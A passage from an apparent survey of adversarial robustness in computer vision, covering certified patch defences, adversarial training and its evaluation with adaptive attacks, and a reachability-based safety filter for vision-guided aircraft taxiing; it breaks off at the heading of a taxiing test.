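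Minority Reports can't certify a clean image that gets a wrong label under even one mask. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to many of these images by using the network's confidence. Its system, HiCert, raises an alarm if any masked version of an image gets a different label from the full image or has a confidence below a threshold. It certifies a clean image if every masked version with a wrong label has a confidence below that threshold. If an attacker adds a patch that makes the network mislabel a certified image, one of the masks covers the patch, and that masked version is the same as it would be without the patch. It has either the true label, which differs from the patched image's label, or a wrong label with low confidence. HiCert raises the alarm in both cases.

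For a 2% patch on ImageNet, this reduced the gap between clean and certified accuracy from 9.1 percentage points, the previous best, to 0.1. But an image counts as certified here if every harmful patched version raises an alarm, even if the clean image raises one too, so the false-alarm rate matters as much as the gap.

### Traffic signs

The object in an ImageNet photograph is usually large enough to recognise with a piece missing, but a traffic sign's class can depend on a few digits at its centre. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested double masking on GTSRB, a German collection of cropped sign photographs in 43 classes.

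They used a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, with images of 128 × 128 pixels and assumed a patch of 20 × 20 pixels, or 2.4% of the picture. On a sign 60 cm wide that fills the frame, this would be a sticker about 9 cm across. The formulas above give 36 masks of 38 × 38 pixels and therefore 666 pairs. An image is certified only if the network classifies the sign correctly under all 666 pairs.

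The ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 99.2% of the clean images correctly without the defence and 96.1% with it, but its certified accuracy was only 4.8%. A smaller network's certified accuracy was 1.7%, because masks over the centre of the image caused many errors. Each of the four central masks produced an error rate between 50% and 59%, compared with about 3% for a single mask near the border. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test received a certificate, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike once a mask hides the digits.

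Saxena and colleagues then trained the same networks on masked images. Every training image had two masks from the defence's own set, and half of the time the program drew one of them from the 16 positions nearest the centre. They left the defence and the certification procedure unchanged, so the theorem still applies. The results for the ResNet-50 were:

| Training | Clean accuracy with defence | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack with defence |
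|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| On masked images | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

With ordinary training, the defended network scored slightly lower under attack than the undefended one, which scored 76.6%. The network misread so many masked signs that the second round often produced the wrong label.

The certified accuracy of 60.0% is a lower bound for every patch in the threat model. The 85.7% applies only to the attack tested, which optimised each patch against the undefended network at one random position. An adaptive attack on the whole defence could do more damage. Saxena and colleagues tested 2,000 of the 12,630 available images and trained each network only once. The 60.0% has a sampling standard error of about one percentage point, which does not include differences between training runs. The study gives no separate certified accuracy for speed-limit signs after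 the new training. Training can teach a network to use the visible edge of a digit, but it can't restore digits that two masks hide completely. All the patches were digital, and the test used cropped signs, whereas commercial sign readers, which a later section covers, first have to find the sign.

### Images that already carry a patch

The certificates above are for clean test images with known labels. A deployed system would need to certify the image it receives, which may already carry a patch. The earlier symmetry argument holds for patches, so a certificate for the received image would prove that the unaltered image gets the same label. Double masking can't certify a patched image, even when it returns the right label.

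A deployed system doesn't know the true label, so it has to check whether every doubly masked version of an image gets the same label as the full image. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a clean image x passes this check, then any patched version x′ that the network F labels differently, so that F(x′) ≠ F(x), fails it. The mask that covers the patch turns x′ into x∖m*, which gets the label F(x) because x passed the check. At least one masked version of x′ therefore gets a different label from x′.

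Preparing for two patches doesn't help if the system applies the same test to every input. It would need more masks, but a patched image would still disagree with its own masked versions. MRCert instead uses different tests for inputs that look clean and inputs that look patched:

1. If all doubly masked versions get the same label as the full image, it returns that label. It adds a certificate if all triply masked versions also agree.
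2. Otherwise it looks for a mask whose label stays the same when any two further masks are added, and returns that label. It adds a certificate if, for some first mask, the label stays the same under any three further masks.
3. Otherwise it looks for two masks whose joint label withstands any two further masks, and returns that label without a certificate.
4. If all of this fails, it returns the label of the full image, again without a certificate.

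The proof for a patched input x′ resembles the one for double masking. Suppose that under some mask m₁, the label remains A whichever three masks the program adds. Let x″ be any image that differs from x′ by one patch, and let m₂ cover that patch. With both m₁ and m₂ in place, x″ and x′ are identical, and the label is A even under any two more masks. Each of the first three rules requires agreement among a group of masked images that always includes one with both m₁ and m₂ in place, so none of these rules can return a label other than A. The fourth rule never applies, because m₁ and m₂ satisfy the third. The unaltered image x differs from x′ by one patch, so MRCert also labels x as A.

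To test this, the team attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each covering 0.5% of the picture. The undefended network then mislabelled 427 of them (85.4%). MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for about 150 of these 427 (35.1%), a share that Zhou and colleagues call the adversarial certified accuracy. PatchCURE scored 0%, as the theory predicts. Each certificate is a proof, but MRCert's percentage depends on the attack that produced the patches.

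A stronger measure covers every possible patch. An image is round-trip certified if the system is sure to return the right label and a certificate for the clean image and for all its patched versions. For MRCert, this requires the clean image to keep its label under any four masks. Voting over strips can also achieve it, but needs twice the usual lead, since the patch may use up half of it. The table compares MRCert with PatchCURE and with VOT, a recent smoothing method, on ImageNet:

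| Patch | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| 16 pixels | VOT | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| 32 pixels | VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

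The 38.7% figure can be higher than the 35.1% figure because it is a share of all clean images, while the 35.1% figure excludes images on which the attack failed even without the defense.

At the usual patch size of 32 pixels, only about one photograph in six is guaranteed to keep its certificate after an attack. MRCert also certifies fewer clean images than PatchCURE. A set of 36 masks has 66,711 combinations of up to four, but the team built on PatchCURE's fast design and ran certification on the 50,000 ImageNet test images in 34 hours on one graphics card, about 2.4 seconds each. The certificates assume that the received image has at most one patch of the stated size.

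### Patches of another size, shape or number

All the masking methods need an estimate of the patch size. If the estimate is too large, the guarantee still holds, but the number of certificates falls. For example, if a designer prepares for a patch of 64 × 64 pixels and the attacker uses one of 32 × 32, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is 46.1% instead of 62.1%, while its clean accuracy hardly changes.

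Underestimating the patch's size can void the guarantee. With the 64-pixel masks described above, a patch 33 pixels wide can occupy columns 32 to 64. The first mask ends at column 63 and the next begins at column 33, so neither covers the whole patch. The defence may still return the right label, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

Certified accuracy also depends on the patch's shape. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal considered every rectangle of up to 1% of the picture, from near-squares to lines one pixel thick, and showed that six mask shapes are enough to cover them all. For instance, a rectangle between 6 and 12 pixels high can't be wider than 83 pixels, so a 12 × 83 mask covers it. Certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet photographs was 49.8% for these rectangles, compared with 68.2% for a square patch of the same area.

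A defence against two patches must treat each pair of masks as a single mask, and the clean image must keep its label under every combination of four masks. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two squares that each covered 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against one square covering 2%. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor VOT could certify a single 224 × 224 image against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels or more.

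### Pictures with several objects

A multi-label classifier has to list every class of object in an image, such as the dog, bicycle and people in a street scene. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and applies double masking to each. All the classes share the same masked images, so this adds little computation.

A certificate then covers single classes instead of the whole list. For each image, the program counts the objects it is sure to report (TP), the largest number of false reports a patch could cause (FP) and the largest number of objects a patch could hide (FN). This gives

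certified precision = TP/(TP + FP) and certified recall = TP/(TP + FN).

These bounds assume that one patch can cause every error at once. Suppose the dog and the bicycle are vulnerable only to a patch at the bottom left, and the people only to one near the top. If the program counts each class separately, it can't guarantee any of the three. But a single patch can't be in both places, so at least one class is still recognized and the certified recall is 1/3. PatchDEMUX records the vulnerable positions for each class and calculates the bound from the single worst position.

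The tests used about 41,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 classes of object, and a patch covering 2% of the picture. Average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, was 91.1% without the defence and 85.3% with it. The certified value was 44.9%, of which the argument about positions contributed about three points. Jacob and colleagues attribute the large gap to small objects, which a mask can easily hide. When they assumed a patch covering 32% of the picture, certified average precision fell close to zero, while clean average precision was still about 70%.

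An object detector also has to say where each object is, which makes a guarantee harder to define. A patch on a person's clothing can be enough to hide them from the detector. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared two certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, with nine that have no proof. With one attacking patch per scene, a standard detector, YOLOv3, detected people with an average precision of 32.2%. ObjectSeeker raised this to 69.2% and DetectorGuard to 68.5%, but the best defence without a proof, NutNet, reached 87.4%. With two patches, the certified defences lost less than half a point, while NutNet lost more than three.

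All of these figures, including those for the certified defences, measure performance under one particular attack, not how many people the proofs cover. Zheng and colleagues also found that attacks designed against a particular defence could substantially bypass many of the unproven defences, including NutNet. The certified defences rule out such attacks, but only for the number and size of patches they assume. ObjectSeeker checks every possible patch position, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. The comparison lists no result for either certified defence with three patches.

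## Defences tested by attack

In the comparison of object detectors, NutNet detected the most people when the attacker used a single patch, but it has no proof of robustness. Most published defences also lack one. Their designers attack the defended model and report its accuracy under those attacks, called empirical robust accuracy, which a stronger attack could lower.

### Adversarial training

The most durable of these defences is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They treat it as the min-max problem given earlier for certified training, in which the designer chooses the weights θ that minimise the average, over images, of the largest loss L an attacker can cause within the perturbation set. Adversarial training uses the loss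 on the worst image an attack finds in place of the true maximum.

The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Despite its name, it climbs the loss. It starts from a random image z in the perturbation set and repeats the step

z ← Π( z + η · sign(∇L(θ, z, y)) ).

The gradient ∇L shows whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the loss. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attack can move every pixel by the full step η, so it needs only the sign of the gradient. The projection Π then returns the image to the perturbation set, here by clipping each value to within ε of the original.

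Take the three-pixel image (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) again, with ε = 0.03 and η = 0.02, and start from the unaltered image:

1. The first step gives (0.48, 0.22, 0.78). A scores 1.26 and B scores 1.24, so the label is still A.
2. The second step gives (0.46, 0.24, 0.76), which the projection clips to (0.47, 0.23, 0.77). A scores 1.24 and B scores 1.26, and the label flips.

Random testing found such an image once in 324 draws.

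During training, the program runs PGD on every image and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions. If z is the true worst case, the gradient of the loss at z shows how to change the weights to lower the worst-case loss. ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD may not find the true worst case, so Mądry and colleagues rely on experiments to show that the method works. On CIFAR-10 they used seven PGD steps per image. Each step takes one forward and one backward run of the network, as does the weight update, so training takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

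Training against an attack that takes a single large step required less computation but failed. The network learned to handle the narrow range of images that this attack produces and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks failed by giving every image the same label.

The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

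The case for stopping there was that PGD seemed to find nearly the worst image every time. When the team started it from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD withstands any gradient-based attack, and wrote of "a concrete security guarantee". It is not a guarantee in the sense used here, because PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas proving robustness this way would require showing that the worst-case loss itself is low. The team conceded that isolated worse images might exist.

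### How a weak attack flatters a defence

An attack that follows the gradient fails when the gradient is useless, even if the network is no safer. Suppose someone multiplies both scores of the three-pixel classifier by 10,000. Every image keeps its label, so the same adversarial images still exist. But A's lead is now 1,000, and the probability of B, about e^(−1000), is too small for the computer to store. The computed gradient of the standard loss is therefore exactly zero, and PGD started from the original image never moves.

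Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Dividing the scores by a constant fixed this, and the same attack then measured the defence's robustness much more accurately.

Rounding each pixel to the nearest 0.05 before classifying has a similar effect. Tiny changes don't alter the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, but an attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. On the toy image this gives (0.47, 0.23, 0.77) as before, which the defence rounds to (0.45, 0.25, 0.75). The rounding helps the attacker here by increasing B's lead from 0.02 to 0.10.

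*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) generalised this trick. The attacker runs the defence normally in the forward direction but, when computing the gradient, replaces any part that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth approximation. If the defence adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

They applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers had all claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Under the designers' own threat models, the new attacks broke six of these completely, reducing their accuracy to 9% or less, and one partially. The two remaining defences were forms of adversarial training, and the method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with the original report.

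Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that an attack is underperforming:

- A one-step attack does better than a repeated one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger ε does not raise the success rate.

If the attack were working properly, each of these five signs would be impossible or nearly so. The absence of all five proves little, though researchers soon began to treat it as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the signs do not characterise every case of gradient obfuscation and cannot serve as a conclusive test, particularly for defences that inject noise into the network.

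By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack by their own designers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from major conferences and circumvented them all. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field, but they did not exclude any that withstood their attacks. They needed no new techniques. The designers had often reused attacks that broke earlier defences, without adapting them to their own.

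One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which values survive, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient at one point is almost useless for predicting the scores at nearby points. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a version that also used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, which smoothed out the abrupt changes, and reduced the accuracy to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have done far better. k-Winners-Take-All had probably made the gradients unreliable for the attack used in training as well as the one used in testing.

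Another defence was a detector that relied on the observation that noise changes the scores of adversarial images more than those of ordinary ones. This was true of images produced by standard attacks, which either stop just across the boundary, where noise easily changes the label, or continue until the network is abnormally confident. The designers reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks. In the re-evaluation, the attacker took an ordinary image of another class and altered the attacked image until its scores matched those of the ordinary one. The simpler version of the detector then caught 17% of attacks, and it caught none once the attacker also allowed for the noise.

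Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each must be designed for the defence it targets. If so, the measured accuracy of a new defence under attack depends partly on how hard its designers tried to break it, and they have little reason to try hard.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein looked for a minimum test that leaves the designer no choices. Their program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the previous ones failed to flip:

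1. A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with a step of 2ε, halves it when progress stalls, and resumes from the best image found so far.
2. The same attack with a loss that divides the lead of the correct class by the distance between the highest and third-highest scores, or a close variant of this. Multiplying all the scores by 10,000 leaves this ratio unchanged, so that fault no longer hides anything.
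3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label.
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses no gradients at all.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four. When tested on more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the designers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points.

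*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. It fixes the dataset, the norm and ε so that every model faces the same attacker. It excludes models that have zero gradients, use random components or solve an optimisation problem for each image, since no standard attack tests these reliably. If AutoAttack flags its own result as doubtful, the organisers run adaptive attacks themselves, and they list any lower accuracy that outsiders find. This partly answers the objection that adaptive attacks can't be automated. The leaderboard mainly admits models for which the automatic attack seems adequate, and its figures don't apply to the others.

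Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the leading entries in July 2026, alongside the best published accuracy of any ordinary model on the same dataset:

| Dataset and attacker | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
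| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

All four leading models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that simplifies a network's internal features after robust training. No model on the leaderboard is newer than 2024, so stronger unsubmitted models may exist. The CIFAR-10 figure at 8/255 has risen substantially from 45.8% in 2017 and 66.56% in early 2021.

Part of the shortfall in clean accuracy is because the ordinary models in the last column have better architectures. Where Bunzel could compare robust and ordinary models with exactly the same architecture, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

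### Tested and proved accuracy compared

The table sets the leading tested models beside certified networks from earlier sections. A dash marks a missing figure.

| CIFAR-10 attacker | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.28% | – |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |
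| ℓ2 0.5 | MeanSparse | 95.51% | 87.28% | – |
| ℓ2 0.5 | LipNeXt, with generated images | 92.7% | – | at most 55.8% |

LipNeXt's 55.8% applies to a radius of 0.42, and its certified accuracy can only be lower at 0.5. Randomised smoothing with a well-chosen noise level certified 57.0% at 0.5. The best tested figure is therefore about 35 points higher than the best proved figure for ℓ∞ and about 30 points higher for ℓ2.

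For a single network, a gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can mean that the attacks missed adversarial images, that the proofs are too loose, or both. For adversarially trained networks, loose proofs probably account for most of the gap. Verifiers certified none of the images tested on two such networks, while the results under attack have been stable. For the three leading models of early 2021, the best known attack brought accuracy at most 0.06 points below AutoAttack's figure. This is only modest evidence, because that attack also used gradients and may miss the same adversarial images as AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues also hold that attacks usually give the tighter bound, which is why RobustBench doesn't measure certified accuracy. Still, one paper reduced the k-Winners-Take-All defence's accuracy under attack from 50.0% to 0.16%, and readers could not have detected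 the problem from the way the defence's designers reported the 50.0%.

Another cause of the difference between MeanSparse and AD-CERT is that AD-CERT's training restricted it to functions that a verifier can handle, which left it less robust than MeanSparse appears to be. A perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 points to AD-CERT's certified accuracy, because its accuracy under attack is only that much higher. To close the gap, researchers would have to prove the robustness of networks like MeanSparse or find an easily verified network that is equally good. In ℓ2 they have made some progress, at least on unaltered images, where LipNeXt's accuracy is within three points of the tested leader's.

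### PROSAC

A statistical test can make the result of an attack more precise without turning it into a certificate. An ordinary test covers only a sample of images and uses attack settings chosen by the tester. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) addresses both weaknesses.

Fix an attack, a norm and a limit ε. Let λ stand for the attack's settings, such as its step size and number of steps, and let A_λ(x) be the image it makes from x. The risk under these settings is the probability that a random image is labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it,

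R_λ = P( F(x) = y and F(A_λ(x)) ≠ y ),

and R* is the largest R_λ over all the settings on a list. Feng and colleagues call a model (α, ζ)-safe if it passes a test that satisfies

P( declare R* ≤ α, when in fact R* > α ) ≤ ζ.

The test works as follows:

1. Attack n random images that played no part in training, using settings λ, and record the share R̂ that the attack flips.
2. Compute a p-value, which bounds the probability of so few flips if the true risk were above α: p(λ) = min{ exp(−n · h(R̂, α)), e · P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈n · R̂⌉) }, where h(a, b) = a · log(a/b) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) and Bin(n, α) counts successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability α.
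3. Take the largest p-value over all settings, p*, and declare the model safe if p* ≤ ζ.

Taking the largest p-value, p*, extends the result to every setting. If some setting has a risk above α, its p-value falls to ζ or below with probability at most ζ. Since p* is at least as large as that p-value, the same bound applies to p*.

The experiments used n = 1,000 ImageNet images, α = 0.10 and ζ = 0.05. With these values, a model passes if the attack, under its most harmful settings, changes the model's prediction on at most 80 images. An observed rate of 8% or lower is therefore needed to support the claim that the true rate is at most 10%.

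Attacking 1,000 images under every setting takes a lot of computation, so the program searches for the highest p-value without trying them all. After each trial, it estimates the p-values of the untried settings and moves to one where the p-value looks high or is very uncertain. The search may miss the maximum, so the theorem uses a threshold stricter than ζ. However, the formula for that threshold contains a constant that the paper doesn't specify, so a user can't calculate the exact threshold.

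Feng and colleagues tested three vision transformers, three ResNets and three adversarially trained models against two white-box and two black-box attacks. The transformers did better than the ResNets, and larger models did better than smaller ones within each family. Adversarial training improved the results but lowered clean accuracy. These rankings are based on p-values at various limits ε. A p-value here measures how strong the evidence is that the risk is below 10%, not how large the risk is.

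The definition of risk also favours inaccurate models. It counts only images that the model labelled correctly before the attack, so a model with 5% clean accuracy has a risk of at most 5% and passes the test at α = 0.10 whatever the attacker does. A buyer would need to see the clean accuracy as well as the verdict.

The more serious limit is the attack itself. R* is the worst case over the settings of one attack, and a true worst case ranges over every image in the perturbation set. Since the attack finds only some of the harmful images,

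R* ≤ P( F(x) = y and F(x′) ≠ y for some x′ ∈ S(x) ).

Proving that a model's error rate under one attack is below α does not limit its error rate under other attacks. In the original k-Winners-Take-All paper, the PGD attack failed because the gradient was misleading, and a search over step sizes and numbers of steps might have failed too. The attack that worked averaged the gradient over 20,000 points, which ordinary PGD has no setting for. A model like this could pass PROSAC for PGD while being robust on almost no images.

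Feng and colleagues propose the method for companies that must show resilience under the EU's AI Act. It would improve on a bare accuracy figure, provided the attack, the norm and ε are reported with the verdict. But the word "certification" in the paper's full title suggests a broader guarantee. Certified accuracy on a random sample of test images does bound the risk from every attack in the threat model, using much the same statistics.

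### When a test is the reasonable choice

On ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255, the leading tested model is 62% accurate under attack, but practically nothing can be proved against this attacker. The model is a large transformer, which Lipschitz methods can't yet certify at useful radii. Smoothing would need noise of 1.6 times the range from black to white, half the amount calculated earlier for 8/255. Adversarial training also scales poorly to larger models and does not carry over from one threat model to another, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which finds no defence that satisfactorily combines scale, proof and practical robustness.

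*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists physical attacks that use projected light, printed clothing, imitation rain and sound. Patch certificates cover a sticker of known size, but nobody has an exact formula for what a patterned shirt looks like as its wearer walks, so a designer also has to test a defence against this kind of attack by attacking it.

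Limited computing power is not always a reason to choose a tested defence over one with a guarantee. An adversarially trained network labels an image in a single run, so it can suit a camera whose processor is too small for smoothing or double masking. But a Lipschitz network, which has a guarantee, also needs only one run.

Tested defences are still not adequate for systems on which lives depend. *Safety-critical computer vision* (Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth, 2023) ran many combinations of attacks and defences on ResNets and compared the failure rates with industrial safety standards, which allow far less than one failure in a million for the most dangerous functions. Every configuration missed the standard by a wide margin. Every defence also reduced accuracy on unaltered images, and a defence that helped against one attack often did not help against another. An accuracy of 75% under attack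 and a certified accuracy of 40% both fall far short of such a standard.

A robustness figure measured by attack also needs retesting as new attacks appear. Rando, Zhang and colleagues write in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that even robustness to small ℓp changes remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that many evaluations still lack rigour. Anyone who relies on such a figure should know which attacks produced it, pay outsiders to try new ones, and have a plan for when one succeeds.

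## From correct perception to safe behaviour of the whole system

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack both measure performance on individual images. A car or an aircraft acts on thousands of images in a row, and whether it does harm depends on where those actions take it.

Many misread images do no harm. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), from the car supplier Bosch, describes a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. If the car is travelling at 30 km/h and its detector misses a person 500 metres away, the error almost certainly has no effect on safety. The usual metrics still count it the same as missing a person directly in front of the car. Missing someone in a single frame is also mostly harmless, because tracking software can fill the gap. Missing the same person in many consecutive frames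 is far more serious, but an average over images does not distinguish the two cases.

Correct labels do not guarantee safety. A car may recognise a stop sign correctly but too late to brake. Many controllers use measurements instead of labels, and a small measurement error can cause great damage if it persists. Suppose an aircraft taxies at 5 metres per second and an attack makes its heading look straight when it is 1° off. The aircraft then drifts sideways by about 9 centimetres per second. If nothing else corrects its course, it is 10 metres from the centreline in less than two minutes, even though the heading estimate was never more than 1° wrong.

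A guarantee for the whole system therefore has to cover the closed loop, in which each image leads to an action and each action changes the next image. Let x_t be the state of the system at step t, such as the aircraft's position and heading. One step of the loop is

y_t = h(x_t) (the camera produces an image),

ỹ_t = y_t + Δ_t, with ‖Δ_t‖∞ ≤ ε (the attacker alters it),

u_t = K(ỹ_t) (the controller chooses an action),

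x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t) (the system moves).

Here d_t is a bounded disturbance such as wind. A function c describes the safe states, with c(x) ≥ 0 if x is safe. For a runway with edges 10 metres from the centreline, c(x) is 10 minus the aircraft's distance from that line. The system is safe from a starting state x₀ if

c(x_t) ≥ 0 at every step t, for all permitted Δ₀, Δ₁, … and all permitted disturbances.

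The attacker may choose a new alteration at every step. The definition allows these alterations to change the vision network's output, and even the controller's actions, as long as no series of such changes takes the system out of the safe states.

### Acting safely without knowing the exact state

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) describes a safety filter that meets this definition under two assumptions. A safety filter is a program that checks each command from the controller and replaces it if it could lead to danger. Most existing filters assume that the estimate of the system's state is exact, which is false if a neural network produces the estimate from images that an attacker may have altered.

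GUARDIAN first works out where the system could be. Given the received image ỹ, the unaltered image y must lie within ε of it, by the same symmetry argument that applies to certified labels. The verifier CROWN, described earlier, computes a lower and an upper bound on the network's estimate over all images within ε of ỹ. The estimate for the unaltered image lies between them. Even without an attack, the network makes errors of up to some known size e, so GUARDIAN extends the range by e at both ends:

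X_t = [lower bound − e, upper bound + e].

The true state lies in X_t. For example, the network may estimate that an aircraft is 3 metres right of the centreline, while CROWN proves that every image within ε would give an estimate between 2.5 and 5.5 metres. If e is 0.5 metres, the aircraft is between 2 and 6 metres right of the centreline.

The filter then needs a definition of which states are dangerous. An aircraft on the runway is already in danger if it is moving outwards too fast to stop before the edge. In a simplified version, let p be the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and v its outward speed in metres per step, and let the controller change v by at most 1 per step. At p = 5 and v = 3, the aircraft moves outwards by at least 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres before it stops, which puts it at least 11 metres from the centreline and off the runway.

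A value function V captures this. V(x) is the smallest safety margin the system will ever have, starting from x, if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as harmful as possible. A computer finds it by working backwards from a final step T:

V_T(x) = c(x),

V_k(x) = min( c(x), max over u of min over d of V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) ).

As the number of steps grows, the result settles on V. This calculation is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. In the simplified example, without disturbances and with v a whole number of at least 0, the answer is

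V = 10 − p − v(v + 1)/2,

which is −1 for p = 5 and v = 3. The system can stay safe indefinitely from every state with V ≥ 0, and Rober and colleagues write Ω* for the set of these states.

At each step, GUARDIAN evaluates the controller's command u by its worst result over all the states the aircraft could be in:

Φ(u) = min over s in X_t and over d of V(f(s, u, d)).

If Φ(u) is at least 0, the command goes through. Otherwise GUARDIAN replaces it with the command that makes Φ as large as possible.

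Suppose the outward speed is 2 and the controller commands no change. Applying the formula to the next state gives a value of 5 − p. An ordinary filter would use the estimate p = 3, obtain 2 and allow the command. GUARDIAN also checks p = 6, where the value is −1, so it overrides the command and reduces the outward speed by 1. The value is then 7 − p, which is at least 1 for every possible position.

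### The theorem and its two assumptions

The theorem of Rober and colleagues is that if the true state starts in Ω* and two assumptions hold, it stays in Ω* at every later step. The proof takes one step at a time:

1. If GUARDIAN lets the command through, every state in X_t leads to a state with V ≥ 0. The true state is in X_t, so it also leads to one.
2. If GUARDIAN overrides the command and the replacement has Φ ≥ 0, the same reasoning applies.
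3. If even the best replacement has Φ < 0, then some state in X_t may be beyond saving. The true state is not, because it is in Ω*, so some command would keep it safe. The first assumption implies that the replacement does at least as well for the true state as that command.

The third case can arise when the range is very wide. If p in the example could be anywhere from 2 to 8 metres, the strongest correction gives 7 − 8 = −1 for the outermost position. But an aircraft at 8 metres with an outward speed of 2 would already be outside Ω*, which the starting condition rules out. The true position at this speed is therefore at most 7 metres, and the strongest correction still works from there.

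This argument relies on all the endangered states needing the same correction, which the first assumption ensures. It requires V to be smooth near the edge of Ω*. It also requires that, for any convex group of states in that area, there is one direction of control that does not lower V for any of them. On the right side of a runway, for example, steering further left has to help in every endangered state. Designers can check this assumption before deployment.

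The second assumption limits the width of X_t. Whenever GUARDIAN intervenes, each possible state must either lie in one such group near the edge or be so far inside Ω* that no single command could move it outside. If the aircraft might be at either the left or the right edge, the two possibilities require opposite corrections and the proof fails. In Rober and colleagues' example, a system with one coordinate that must stay between −1 and 1, the guarantee holds unless the range of possible values extends both below −0.9899 and above 0.9899.

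The width of the range depends on how the network responds to each image, so the system can check the second assumption only while it is running. Rober and colleagues describe no fallback for steps where the check fails. An operator would need one, such as stopping the aircraft, and would have to show that the fallback is also safe.

The error bound e is probably the weakest part of the guarantee, because it is measured, while the bound on the attack's effect is proved. Rober and colleagues propose calibrating e after training. Calibration on a finite set of images measures the error only on those images, and an unusual shadow or a wet runway might cause a larger error even without an attacker. The true state could then lie outside X_t, and the filter could not detect this.

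### The taxiing test

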